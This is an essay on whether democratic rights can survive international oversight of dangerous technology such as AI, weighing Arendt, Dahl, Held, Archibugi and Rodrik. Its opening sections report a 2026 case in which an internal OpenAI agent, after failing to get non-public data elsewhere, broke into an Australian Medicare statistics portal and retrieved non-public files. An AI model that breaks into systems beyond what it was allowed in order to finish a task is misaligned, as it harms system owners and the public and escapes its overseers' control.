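# National democratic rights and international oversight of dangerous technology

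## Rights secured by states and risks that cross borders

Democratic rights are the rights to vote, speak, associate, be represented and have a court review the use of public power. People hold them mainly through the institutions of a single state, but some technologies can injure people in countries that had no part in the decision to build or use them. Fallout from the Chernobyl reactor reached much of Europe in 1986, and an engineered pathogen could travel further. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same worry. The usual proposal is international oversight, in which a body that answers to more than one state sets standards, monitors activity, verifies compliance or enforces rules. Such a body is not accountable to any single electorate, and a citizen who objects to its decisions may find no court able to overturn them.

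Proposals differ over how much of this work should be done outside the state. Some would keep authority in national hands or have separate democracies write shared rules. Others would have national regulators license firms while an international body certifies those regulators (jurisdictional certification), send international inspectors into firms, or build institutions above the state that answer to individuals as well as governments (cosmopolitan democracy). The choice among them depends largely on what an injured person can get from existing institutions, which an incident in Australia in 2026 shows fairly exactly.

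### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 the American company OpenAI was using an AI agent (a program that browses websites and executes commands with little human supervision) to research a question about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, largely from Australian government emails. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards usual in public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

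OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. The company found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. This conflicts with Edison's account in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, which lists credentials among the things retrieved, though that is a thin source for a serious claim.

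By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented its agent's hack of an Australian government health portal. It wrote to the Australian authorities on 10 September, using an address for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message the following afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September and the public on 24 September, when, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained of the company's delay and promised to examine why the government's systems had not detected the hack.

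On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. Australia therefore depended on a foreign company choosing to tell it about an intrusion into its health system.

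### What the national base of rights could and could not do

A state makes democratic rights enforceable through its constitution, courts, parliament, elections and citizenship. A constitution protects some rights from an ordinary majority and sets out who may make law. Courts can answer a complaint with an order that officials must obey. In *Roach v Electoral Commissioner* (2007), for example, a single prisoner, Vickie Roach, challenged a statute that had taken the vote from every serving prisoner. Australia's High Court struck the statute down because the constitution requires that the people choose their parliament.

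A Medicare patient had no remedy as direct as that. Under the constitution, the High Court can issue orders against officers of the Commonwealth, so a patient with a suitable grievance might challenge an unlawful decision by Services Australia, but OpenAI is not such an officer. To bring a civil claim against the company, a patient would ordinarily need to have personally suffered some loss or injury, and almost no patient has if the agent saw no patient records. Even a successful claimant would need an American court's help to collect from assets in the United States.

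In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie named unauthorised access to restricted data as a plausible federal offence, but said a conviction would be hard to get because an agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor must prove that the company or person that deployed the agent had whatever intention or knowledge the offence requires, for acts they may have neither directed nor foreseen. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics, which seems to rework other outlets' stories, also reports that the agent broke no current law. When reporters asked Albanese whether that was why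 OpenAI had not been charged, he did not answer directly, so the legal position remained unclear.

Parliament did better, at least against the Australian government, at obtaining information that officials had hoped to release at a time of their choosing. In November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the responsible minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age reports that they showed the warning had taken nine days to reach the prime minister's office. They also showed that the information security chief at Services Australia had planned to ask OpenAI to agree that nothing about the breach would be published without mutual consent.

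Parliament had no such power over the company's leaders. A separate Senate inquiry invited the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival developer, to appear on 1 October, but neither did. Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*, reported that Anthropic had asked for another date. A Russian-language news item, *Альтман и Амодей пропустят слушания в Сенате Австралии по ИИ* (2026), adds that the Senate cannot compel executives outside the country to appear. Kwon flew in for the Sydney hearing, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend that one too, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

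Citizenship determines who may vote, and elections give ministers a reason to respond to public anger. Australian voters can punish Albanese at the polls for a slow response, but they have no vote over the American officials who decide what OpenAI must do before it releases an experimental agent onto the internet. American law also offered little help. In early September, after earlier incidents with OpenAI's agents, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

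Australia has some leverage over OpenAI, which has staff in the country and partnerships in large data centres there. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) notes that these projects were awaiting government clearance when the news broke. A firm that wants Australian permits and customers has reason to obey Australian law. A developer with no business in Australia would have much less reason to, though its agents could reach the same portal. Australia also faces pressure from Washington, which has already denounced its plans on user safety as censorship.

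### Why one lax state can expose the others

Global technology risk is the risk that a technology built or used in one country does grave harm in many others. The Medicare incident falls well short of that, and Albanese himself called its direct implications minor. But it resembles graver cases in the path of the harm, which runs from a decision in one jurisdiction to a victim in another with no authority in between.

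When a technology's risks cross borders, the least careful country matters more than the average one. If ten states host developers of a dangerous technology, nine strict states might each run a yearly risk of disaster of 0.1 per cent, while one lax state runs a risk of 10 per cent. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − (0.999)⁹ × 0.9, or about 10.8 per cent. Halving the risk in all nine strict states lowers the total only to about 10.4 per cent, while bringing the lax state's risk down to 0.1 per cent lowers it to about 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but the imbalance does not depend on them very much. The lax state may also attract firms that dislike strict rules elsewhere, which would raise its share of the risk further.

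Countries exposed to these risks can partly defend themselves. Kwon told the committee that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites. This advice is self-serving, since it comes from the company whose agent broke in, but it is probably sound. However, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke estimated, according to HeadTopics, that the time between someone finding a software flaw and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. A country that relies only on its own defences would have to repair its systems at that pace while facing agents from every jurisdiction at once.

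### Four tasks of oversight

"Oversight" covers four tasks. Setting standards means deciding what a developer must do. Licensing means granting or refusing permission to build or deploy a technology. Verifying means using evidence beyond a developer's own declarations to check that it meets the standards. Enforcing means penalizing developers that do not.

Different authorities can set standards for a dangerous technology, license its use, inspect it and enforce the rules. In civil nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards and a national regulator licenses the reactor. The agency's inspectors verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, and the United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions on a state that breaks its commitments. No single body governs the whole field, and a dispute over "international control" of nuclear power could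 concern any of these arrangements.

Australia has chosen to take on most of the four itself. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the planned regulator and its penalties. The legislation is due in 2027.

| Task | For the OpenAI agent in June 2026 | Under the Australian plan |
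|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Mainly OpenAI's own rules | Mandatory national safety and security standards |
| Licensing | No Australian authority | No licence announced |
| Verifying | OpenAI's review of its own records, after the event | Independent assessments by Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Enforcing | No charge or penalty by November | Penalties from a new regulator; possibly a crime of failing to prevent harm by a model |

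The plan is less settled than the headlines suggested. Albanese said mandatory reporting was part of what he had accepted, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes text requesting only that the government "consider" it. The government also withheld the review's findings, and Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered, helped conduct the review.

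A reporting duty would still change something. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* records that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome such a law, and both acknowledged that the decision to notify was currently theirs. But compliance would be hard to verify, because a company would report only what it had noticed and was willing to admit, and the evidence is on its own computers. Information Age reports that in the week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI said it was searching about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents, at a cost of more than half a million US dollars a day. Australian assessors could test a model that OpenAI offered in Australia. However, the agent that entered the portal was unreleased, and it is less clear that assessors could observe an unreleased agent at work in California.

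### At which level, and with whose consent

Multilevel governance is political scientists' term for the division of public tasks among local, national, regional and international authorities. In 2003 Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks distinguished two types. Type I consists of general-purpose governments at nested levels, such as Australia's local, state and federal governments. Each level handles many matters, each person belongs to only one government at each level, and the arrangement lasts for generations. Type II consists of single-task bodies, such as those that manage a river or allocate radio frequencies. Their territories overlap, their number has no fixed limit, and governments can create or dissolve them as problems change.

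The distinction matters for rights because elections and general courts belong largely to Type I. A voter who dislikes a government's AI policy can weigh it against hospitals and taxes, and vote accordingly. Few people ever vote for the board of a single-task agency. Hooghe and Marks thought that members of a Type II body could leave it more easily, which protects them in a different way. But an Australian cannot leave the range of an American agent. An international AI body would probably be Type II, so citizens could not vote for its board, and leaving it would not help people in that position. Any control citizens had over it would have to come through the governments that set it up.

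Subsidiarity is the rule that a task goes to the lowest level able to do it adequately. Under the European Union's treaties, for example, the Union may act outside its exclusive powers only where member states cannot sufficiently achieve an aim and the Union can achieve it better. In the Medicare case, Services Australia could patch its own server without a world body. Australia could not detect the agent's activity at the source, which is a reason to move verification to a higher level. Yet the United States, also a national government, could perhaps inspect OpenAI well enough. Subsidiarity only assigns tasks to higher or lower levels, so it does not oblige one state to use its powers for the citizens of another.

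A prior question is who belongs to the demos, the group of people entitled to decide together. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, because people need a way to protect their interests. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone bound by a rule should have a say in it, because those who force others to obey owe them a part in making the rule. The difference seldom matters inside a well-run democracy, since decisions there affect roughly the same people they bind.

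In the Medicare case the two principles conflict. American rules on testing AI agents affected Australians. Researchers lost access to the portal when Services Australia shut it, and the public had to pay for the repair. Under the all-affected principle, Australians therefore had a claim to a say in those rules. So did many other people, because OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with its agents, and an agent could enter almost any poorly protected website. The demos for that one decision would include close to everyone who uses the internet, and nobody could have listed its members beforehand.

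On the all-subjected principle, Australians had no such claim, because American rules on testing bind OpenAI and not Australians, however much weak rules may harm them. The law that Australia now plans would bind OpenAI, and through it managers and engineers in San Francisco who have no vote in Australia. On the same principle, they would have a claim to be heard in Canberra.

The two principles would give more similar results if an international body had real powers. If it could order a company to stop a training run or admit inspectors to a building, it would bind people as well as affect them, and either principle would entitle those people to a say. They would also need a court where they could contest the order. A body that only published standards would bind nobody and put fewer rights at risk, but it could not have made OpenAI write to Canberra in August. The effect on rights therefore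 has to be assessed separately for standards, licences, verification and enforcement, to establish which of these tasks an international body could take over without loss of enforceable rights.

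## The case for keeping authority in the nation state

Defenders of national authority would let an international body publish standards and perhaps collect information, but they think only governments that voters can remove should hold powers that bind people. Most of them accept treaties. They object to a power that no national parliament can take back, mainly because, historically, people who lost their own government have usually found that nobody else would enforce their rights.

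### Rights after the loss of a state

Hannah Arendt, a German Jewish political theorist who had lived without citizenship for more than a decade, drew this lesson from Europe between the two world wars in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). The eighteenth-century American and French declarations had called certain rights inalienable, meaning that they belonged to every human being and did not depend on any government. This claim went untested while nearly everyone was a citizen of some country.

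The peace treaties after the First World War made the League of Nations, rather than the governments of the new states in eastern and southern Europe, the guarantor of minority rights in those states. The new states had roughly 100 million inhabitants, and the treaties classed about 30 per cent of them as minorities in need of special protection. Arendt thought this early attempt at international oversight failed almost at once. The national statesmen who ran the League sympathised with governments that faced hostile populations. In 1922 the League's assembly adopted resolutions on the duties minorities owed their states, though the treaties had mentioned no such duties. Nearly all the governments concerned had signed under protest, and the minorities trusted the League no more than they trusted the governments.

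Countries dealt with foreigners through agreements between governments, so a person who lost one government's protection lost legal standing everywhere. Arendt observed that stateless people were worse off than even enemy aliens in wartime, whose governments still protected them indirectly. A stateless person could improve his legal position by committing a crime, since a jailed criminal at least had a right to be where he was.

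Arendt concluded that the familiar rights depended on another, a "right to have rights". She meant a right to live where others judge a person by actions and opinions, and to belong to some kind of organised community. DeGooyer and Hunt (2018), in *Nothing but human*, trace the phrase to an article she published in 1949. Arendt conceded that Edmund Burke, who had mocked the French declaration and preferred the inherited rights of Englishmen, seemed to have been right in practice. She argued that people had so far recovered their human rights only by recovering or founding a state, and gave Israel as her example.

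Hannah Arendt's history of statelessness is stronger evidence that people need a state than that they can trust the one they have, because states had made people stateless. She also did not say that the community people need must be national. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Hannah Arendt* (2019), she meant membership in some kind of political community. That leaves room for a regional union or even a world body. But Arendt doubted that a world government would solve the problem. She wrote that a highly organised humanity might one day decide by majority vote that it would be better off without some of its members.

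International law has since recognised the need she identified, but it does not oblige any particular state to meet it. Article 15 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to a nationality. However, Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Rights* reports the political theorist Seyla Benhabib's objection that the declaration does not guarantee anyone naturalisation in any country.

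### Dahrendorf on liberty in larger spaces

The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf came to distrust government above the state partly through working in it. He was a European commissioner in the early 1970s, and the British Academy's *Ralf Gustav Dahrendorf* reports that he wrote anonymous articles attacking the Commission and that his authorship became known.

In *Deutsche Illusionen*, an interview with the German weekly Die Zeit (Hofmann and Ross, 2005, issue 5), he said that the institutions he held dear, those of the constitution of liberty, do not transfer to the larger spaces in which people now live. This is narrower than the claim, sometimes attributed to him, that the nation state is the only effective guarantor of civil rights. He agreed with his interviewers that democracy as organised conflict had no real place beyond the nation state. In his view, the party groups in the European Parliament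 existed mainly to bargain over committee chairs and funds, and there was no European public sphere at all. He also saw an enormous danger of technocracy in treating good governance as a substitute for democratic consent.

In the same interview, though, Dahrendorf refused to conclude that nations should shut themselves off. He wanted states to cooperate closely on a legal basis and hoped such cooperation would one day spread across the world. Archibugi (2004), in *Cosmopolitan Democracy and its Critics*, quotes him as comparing proposals for global democracy to "barking at the moon". The two views are compatible, since his reasoning would allow states to agree by treaty to inspect each other's AI laboratories but would make it pointless to elect a world parliament to supervise the inspectors.

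### A citizen's influence and a government's capacity

The American political scientist Robert Dahl explained why citizens of a larger political unit take less direct part in decisions and have to delegate more. He made the argument in "A Democratic Dilemma" (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1994) and restated it with arithmetic in *On Democracy* (1998). If everyone at a meeting speaks for ten minutes, a committee of ten needs an hour and forty minutes, while an assembly of 10,000 needs more than 200 eight-hour days. Electing representatives does not remove the difficulty, because a member of the US House of Representatives who gave each of 400,000 adult constituents ten minutes would need more than twenty years.

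Small political units can be too weak to defend themselves. Athens could not hold off Macedon, and Venice fell to Napoleon without resistance in 1797. A larger unit can generally deal better with the problems that matter most to its citizens, but each citizen has less influence over what it does, and Dahl saw no way to avoid this trade-off.

A citizen's share of the vote is 800 times smaller in a world body of 8 billion voters than in a country of 10 million. The chance of casting the deciding vote is also about 800 times smaller if nobody can predict the exact split and neighbouring splits are about equally likely, because the chance of a tie then falls in inverse proportion to the number of voters. The difference would be only about 28 times if everyone else voted as if by tossing a fair coin, but real electorates lean one way or another. In that coin-toss model, the probability of a tie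 among N other voters is about √(2/πN), or roughly 1 in 4,000 for the country and 1 in 112,000 for the world.

The comparison can also include capacity if a citizen's influence over a danger is defined as their share of the vote multiplied by the share of the danger that the government controls. A national vote then carries more influence than a vote in the world body if the national government controls more than one eight-hundredth (0.125 per cent) of what the world body could, which is almost always the case. Yet a citizen whose government controls only 1 per cent of a danger has hardly any protection from it, however much that vote counts.

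People may also mind losing influence less than the arithmetic would lead one to expect. In *The Past and the Future of Democracy*, a lecture given in Siena, Dahl (1999) argued that citizens chiefly value democracy as a set of enforceable rights and opportunities, whether or not they use them. He cites a study of 1,129 Vermont town meetings held between 1970 and 1994, at which on average only 19 per cent of eligible voters turned up and 7 per cent spoke. His survey evidence on what citizens value came only from Germany and the Netherlands, and he called it a trickle. If he was right, moving authority to a higher level does less damage by diluting people's votes than it does when it leaves them with no court or election through which to enforce their rights.

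### Why Dahl thought international bodies could not be democratic

Dahl's *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) concludes that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". *On Democracy* argues that citizens have little control over foreign policy even in old democracies, and that an international body is more remote from them still. To have as much control over it as they have over their own government, they would need comparable ways to take part and about as much knowledge of its decisions as they have of their government's. Politicians would have to debate those decisions in public and compete for office, and the winners would have to control the body's officials.

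Votes in an international organisation would be hard to distribute. If each person's vote counted equally, India would have about fifty times Australia's weight, and small countries would regularly be outvoted. Giving small countries extra votes would deny equal votes to the citizens of large ones. Whatever the formula, the losers would have to accept decisions that hurt their interests. Dahl thought this probably required a common identity and a political culture that might take generations to form. He considered it highly unlikely that any international organisation would meet all these conditions. Without them, ministers, officials and business leaders would settle most questions by bargaining.

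His main evidence was the European Union. It had elections and a parliament, but he wrote that its democratic processes did little except ratify results. That evidence is now dated, because the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 gave the European Parliament considerably more power over legislation.

Dahl's own account of history also gives some reason to doubt his prediction about international bodies. He told his Siena audience that in 1787 popular government seemed highly dubious for thirteen American states and close to impossible for a growing territory. By the 1830s Alexis de Tocqueville could describe a popular government there that worked. Dahl also admitted in a note that in 1971 he had thought a dramatic change in the number of democracies was unrealistic within a generation or two, and that events had proved him wrong. His prediction therefore deserves less weight than his list of what international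 bodies would need. But a common political culture, which is on that list, takes time to form, and governments that want AI oversight within a few years must work with the loyalties people already have.

### A state or a nation

The claim that rights need a state is different from the claim that they need a nation. A state has courts, police and a legislature, while a nation is a group of people who think of themselves as belonging together through history, culture or descent. If rights need only a state, a federation of several peoples can protect them, and perhaps a much larger union could too. But if they also need a nation, an enlarged state won't protect them until its people feel that they belong together.

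Arendt's argument supports only the first claim. Roy Tsao reads her as holding that a state should bring diverse groups into one body politic and apply the same law to all. In a thesis on her work, Luuk van Rij describes what went wrong as the nation taking over the state, which left marginal groups exposed. Arendt mentions Czech statesmen who hoped to build a second Switzerland but gave up because Switzerland looked like a lucky exception.

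The British philosopher David Miller made a careful case for the second claim in *On Nationality* (1995). Democracy requires people to moderate their demands, give reasons that opponents might accept and put up with losing. Miller argued that they will do so only if they trust their opponents to do the same next time, and that among millions of strangers a shared national identity usually creates that trust. He did not require common descent, and he expected national identities to change as citizens argued about them. A Hungarian member of the European Parliament makes a cruder case in Eurozine's *Nationhood, modernity, democracy*, arguing that a state's authority must rest on its citizens' common cultural and ethnic values, which would put any minority's rights in doubt.

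Miller's argument seems strongest for decisions that require large sacrifices, such as redistributing income. Inspecting a data centre requires much less of the public. Trust would matter more if an international body ordered one country to give up a profitable technology mainly for the safety of others.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel defended the importance of the state without appealing to national feeling. In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005) he argued that a state forces its members to obey and claims to act in their name, which makes them in a sense joint authors of its rules. The state therefore owes them a justification for the inequalities those rules produce. He thought international institutions dealt with governments and did not stand in this relation to individuals. On his view, Australians cannot demand equal treatment from Washington merely because its decisions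 affect them. But Nagel kept some duties to everyone, including respect for basic rights against violence, so his theory does not excuse a government that lets its companies endanger foreigners. He also expected any path to global justice to begin with powerful institutions that lacked legitimacy.

### Rodrik's trilemma

The economist Dani Rodrik described a related conflict in world trade in *The Globalization Paradox* (2011), arguing that a country can combine any two of deep economic integration, national self-government and democracy, but cannot fully have all three. Deep integration requires that differences between national rules no longer hinder trade. A country that wants this and keeps its own government must adopt the rules integration requires, whatever its voters prefer. Combining integration with democracy would require democratic government on the scale of the market, something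 like a world federation. Rodrik preferred to keep national democracy and accept less integration, as governments did for some decades after 1945, when they could restrict flows of capital.

Under Rodrik's approach, each democracy would set its own AI safety rules and keep out products that broke them. This could work for a chatbot sold by subscription. But the approach depends on a country's ability to refuse a transaction, and some technological risks don't involve one. It therefore offers little defence against an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal, since Services Australia was not trading with OpenAI.

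### The American government's objections

The United States government has argued bluntly for keeping authority over AI with nations. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and complained that foreign governments were increasing pressure on American technology companies. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the United Nations Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He said that a good future with AI depended on the freedom and independence of nations. He rejected global governance of AI again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

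Part of this case is the democratic argument that a free people should govern itself through officials it can remove, and that remote bureaucracies give governments with no respect for freedom a way to gain influence. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance. Dahl would have recognised the worry about bureaucracies, and the concern about authoritarian members is serious for any body that admits every state.

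The argument about national advantage is separate. The same plan, titled *Winning the Race*, calls in its opening pages for unchallenged American dominance in technology and aims to have allies build on American chips, models and software. This may persuade an American, but it gives an Australian no reason to leave OpenAI's safety to Washington.

The democratic argument applies to other democracies as well as the United States, but the argument about dominance does not. Australians are also a self-governing people, so the democratic argument supports their right to regulate what foreign companies do in Australia. When the US government denounces Australian plans on user safety as censorship, it is therefore relying on either its commercial interest or a universal right to free speech. If it is relying on a universal right, it is judging another democracy's law by an outside standard, which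 is what it objects to when international bodies do it.

The democratic argument is also weaker against international bodies that have no binding powers. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The United States voted against it, and its delegate said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. But the panel assesses evidence and cannot give orders to any American. The United States has not opposed every kind of international checking, either. In September 2025 President Donald Trump proposed to the same assembly an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

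### Foreign developers and treaties a country can leave

Domestic law alone cannot protect a state's citizens from a foreign developer. Australia's planned regulator could penalise a company, but it could not send inspectors into a laboratory in California or stop a training run there without American consent. The principle of sovereignty that protects Australia's self-government also bars it from enforcing its law on American territory.

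Archibugi, a leading advocate of cosmopolitan democracy, cites the French nuclear tests at Mururoa in the South Pacific in the mid-1990s. France, a long-established democracy, decided on the tests by its own procedures, while people who had no vote there bore the environmental risk. He thinks French voters would have reacted differently to tests near Paris. Australia had taken France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over earlier atmospheric tests. The court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia, but France denied the court's jurisdiction and went on testing. France ended atmospheric tests in 1974 by its own decision, and underground tests in 1996, when it also signed a test-ban treaty.

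Defenders of national authority can best reply that democracies can make treaties without giving up the power to end them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* counts Kant, Rawls and Dahl among the sources of this model, in which governments represent their citizens abroad and can control or revoke the powers they delegate. Under such a treaty, the United States might admit Australian assessors to OpenAI's laboratories in return for similar access to Australian facilities. David Held and Jürgen Habermas wanted individuals to have a more direct say, through institutions above the state. But the treaty would leave each country's courts and elections in place, and its voters could later choose a government that promised to withdraw.

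Britain's departure from the European Union shows that a promised right to leave can be real. Voters chose to leave in 2016, the Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that ministers needed Parliament's authority to give notice of withdrawal, and Britain left in 2020. Elsewhere the power to leave often belongs to the executive. The Australian government can make and end treaties without a parliamentary vote, although it needs legislation to change domestic law. President Trump withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty on aerial observation in 2020 without a vote in Congress. Where a government can withdraw without a vote, parliament does not control the treaty unless national law is changed first.

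The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises three objections to the model. First, only about half of the world's states are democratic, so many people would have no elected government to speak for them. Second, officials of international bodies gain discretion that member states cannot easily control or take back, a problem known as agency slack. This could be acute in AI, where inspectors might soon know more about the models than the ministers who appointed them. Third, private networks make rules without any state having delegated that power, much as OpenAI's agent was governed mainly by the company's own rules in June 2026.

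The right to leave creates a further difficulty, because the careless state has it too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. In the invented example of nine strict states and one lax one, the lax state's departure could raise the yearly risk of disaster from about 1 per cent back to nearly 11 per cent. A treaty on AI could require longer notice, keep inspectors in place until the notice expired and end the departing state's trading benefits. But a newly elected parliament would then have to follow for a time rules that its voters had rejected, or accept heavy trade losses to escape them.

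## The case for democracy above the state

If any government may leave a treaty, the treaty protects people in other countries only as long as the least careful government stays in it. Advocates of cosmopolitan democracy conclude that people need standing in international decisions that does not depend on the goodwill of any government, including their own. They would keep national elections and courts, and add assemblies, courts and enforceable law at the regional and world levels. The British political theorist David Held set out the idea most fully in *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995).

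### Held's argument from self-government

Held's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. People should be free and equal in determining the conditions of their own lives, so long as they respect the same freedom in others.
2. Because they live together, they can do this only by sharing control of the institutions that set those conditions.
3. Many of the decisions that set them now come from other countries, or from markets and organisations that no single country controls.
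4. Control over one's own government is therefore no longer enough.
5. So democratic law must bind power at every level where people exercise it, from the town to the world.

Held called the opening premise the principle of autonomy. Liberal democrats already accept something like it, so Goldblatt, in *At the Limits of Political Possibility*, can present the argument as a criticism of liberal democracy from within. The claim about decisions made elsewhere is a matter of degree. Lupel (2005), in *Tasks of a Global Civil Society*, reports that Held thought cross-border connections had changed, and in many cases reduced, what states could regulate, but had not made states powerless.

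The last step of the argument is the weakest, because someone could grant that citizens have lost control over important decisions and still reply that their elected governments can recover it by treaty. In *Cosmopolitanism*, Held (2003) names three gaps that made him doubt this. The jurisdictional gap is that policy is made nationally for problems that cross borders, so nobody clearly answers for damage done abroad. The incentive gap is that states, with no body above them, are tempted to let others bear the burden of solving shared problems. The participation gap is that many of the states and other groups involved have no adequate voice in the present system. He thought governments typically bargained with each other as a secretive club.

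A treaty with binding rules could close the first two gaps, at least in principle. Only the participation gap requires giving people a say that does not pass through their governments, so the case for world elections depends heavily on that gap.

Lupel's main objection is about how such an order could begin. Democracy implies that people may choose the society they live in, and many would not choose to live under this order. Imposing it on them would contradict the democratic principle it rests on. Held's answer was a global constitutional convention in which states, international organisations, citizens' groups and social movements would seek agreement. This is consistent with that principle, but it gives objectors considerable power to delay.

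### Which decisions belong at which level

Held's 1995 book sets out three tests for choosing the level at which a problem should be handled, because he did not want every cross-border matter to go to a world body. Extensiveness is the range of people, inside and outside a territory, whom the problem significantly affects. Intensity is how severely it affects them, and so how much intervention it justifies. Comparative efficiency is whether a lower level could achieve the aim adequately, which is the rule of subsidiarity. In his 2003 article, Held left housing, sanitation and policing to cities, regions and states, but thought that the environment, world health and economic regulation needed wider institutions.

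On these tests, different questions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, belong at different levels. A safety standard for containing an agent that can reach any website matters in every connected country. The intensity of the effects is harder to judge, since the Medicare breach did little damage but a model that helped someone build a pathogen might kill millions. Separate national standards do badly on the efficiency test because one lax state exposes the others. The tests therefore support a common minimum standard for the gravest dangers, but not world rules on how a hospital or school uses a chatbot, where most of the effects are local and a national parliament can deal with them.

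A decision to license a model can affect people abroad, but a national regulator that applies the common standard can issue the licence at least as well as a world board. The national regulator already has staff, legal power over the firm and courts to supervise it.

Verification is less straightforward, because even if an American agency inspected OpenAI competently, it could not easily convince a rival government that it had done so honestly. If the aim is to reassure people abroad, national inspection is not enough, and some of the checking has to be done internationally. Held's tests do not settle whether international staff should inspect the firms or only the national regulators. Enforcement is similarly divided. National courts can fine a company or close its data centre, but when a government shields its own company, only other governments can press it to stop.

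The tests give little guidance on dangers that are unlikely but enormous. A yearly chance of one in a thousand that a million people die amounts, on average, to a thousand deaths a year, but many people would think it justified more intervention than a thousand deaths in separate accidents. There are also no agreed probabilities for AI disasters, so whoever applied the tests would have wide discretion. Held proposed what Lupel calls a Boundary Court to settle disputes over which level should decide. He expected these disputes to be complex, and thought it better to contest them within a public framework than to leave them to dominant states and companies.

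### Assemblies, courts and seats

In 2003 Held listed five things a cosmopolitan order would need. An assembly of democratic states would pass framework laws and could authorise direct intervention where lower levels failed to protect people in urgent danger. Regional parliaments would make their own rules. Bodies such as the World Trade Organization would open their work to scrutiny, perhaps by elected supervisory boards. Contested priorities could go to cross-border referendums. The order would also have some capacity for enforcement, including peacekeeping.

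Held expected states to survive, but he wanted to end each state's claim to be the only legitimate authority on its territory. In 2003 he wrote that his proposal did not call for reducing state power as such. Critics often read it as a plan to abolish states, and he gave them some reason to when he wrote in 1995 that the sovereign nation state would in due course "wither away".

Archibugi goes further and would drop the concept of sovereignty, because he thinks no ruler or people should be exempt from justifying its actions to others. He distinguishes five levels of government (local, state, interstate, regional and global) and does not rank them. When their powers overlap, courts with an explicit constitutional mandate would decide. He also argues that staying out of common institutions does not keep a country independent. He thinks Norway's autonomy is more at risk than Finland's, because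 Finland can press its concerns inside the European Union and Norway, which twice voted against joining, cannot.

Archibugi's case for a world parliament starts from the G8 summit at Genoa in July 2001, where protesters carried banners reading "You G8, we 6 billion". The leaders could fairly have replied that they, unlike the protesters, had been elected. He argues that only an institution built for the purpose could establish how many of the protest movements' demands most of humanity supports.

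Existing bodies are no substitute for democracy above the state. According to Archibugi's figures from 2004, states with 5 per cent of the world's population could form a majority in the UN General Assembly, while weighting votes by population would have given six states a permanent majority. A parliament of 1,000 seats allotted strictly by population would have one member for about 8 million people, and more than eighty states would be too small to have their own member. The European Parliament handles this problem by giving small countries more seats per person, so a Maltese citizen's vote carries about nine times the weight of a German's.

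Unfair or absent elections are a more serious problem than the arithmetic of allocating seats. The V-Dem Institute, a research centre in Gothenburg, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocratic governments in 2024. Without India, where elections are competitive but, in V-Dem's view, unfair, the figure is about 54 per cent. Either way, governments that rig or forbid elections could fill more than half the seats.

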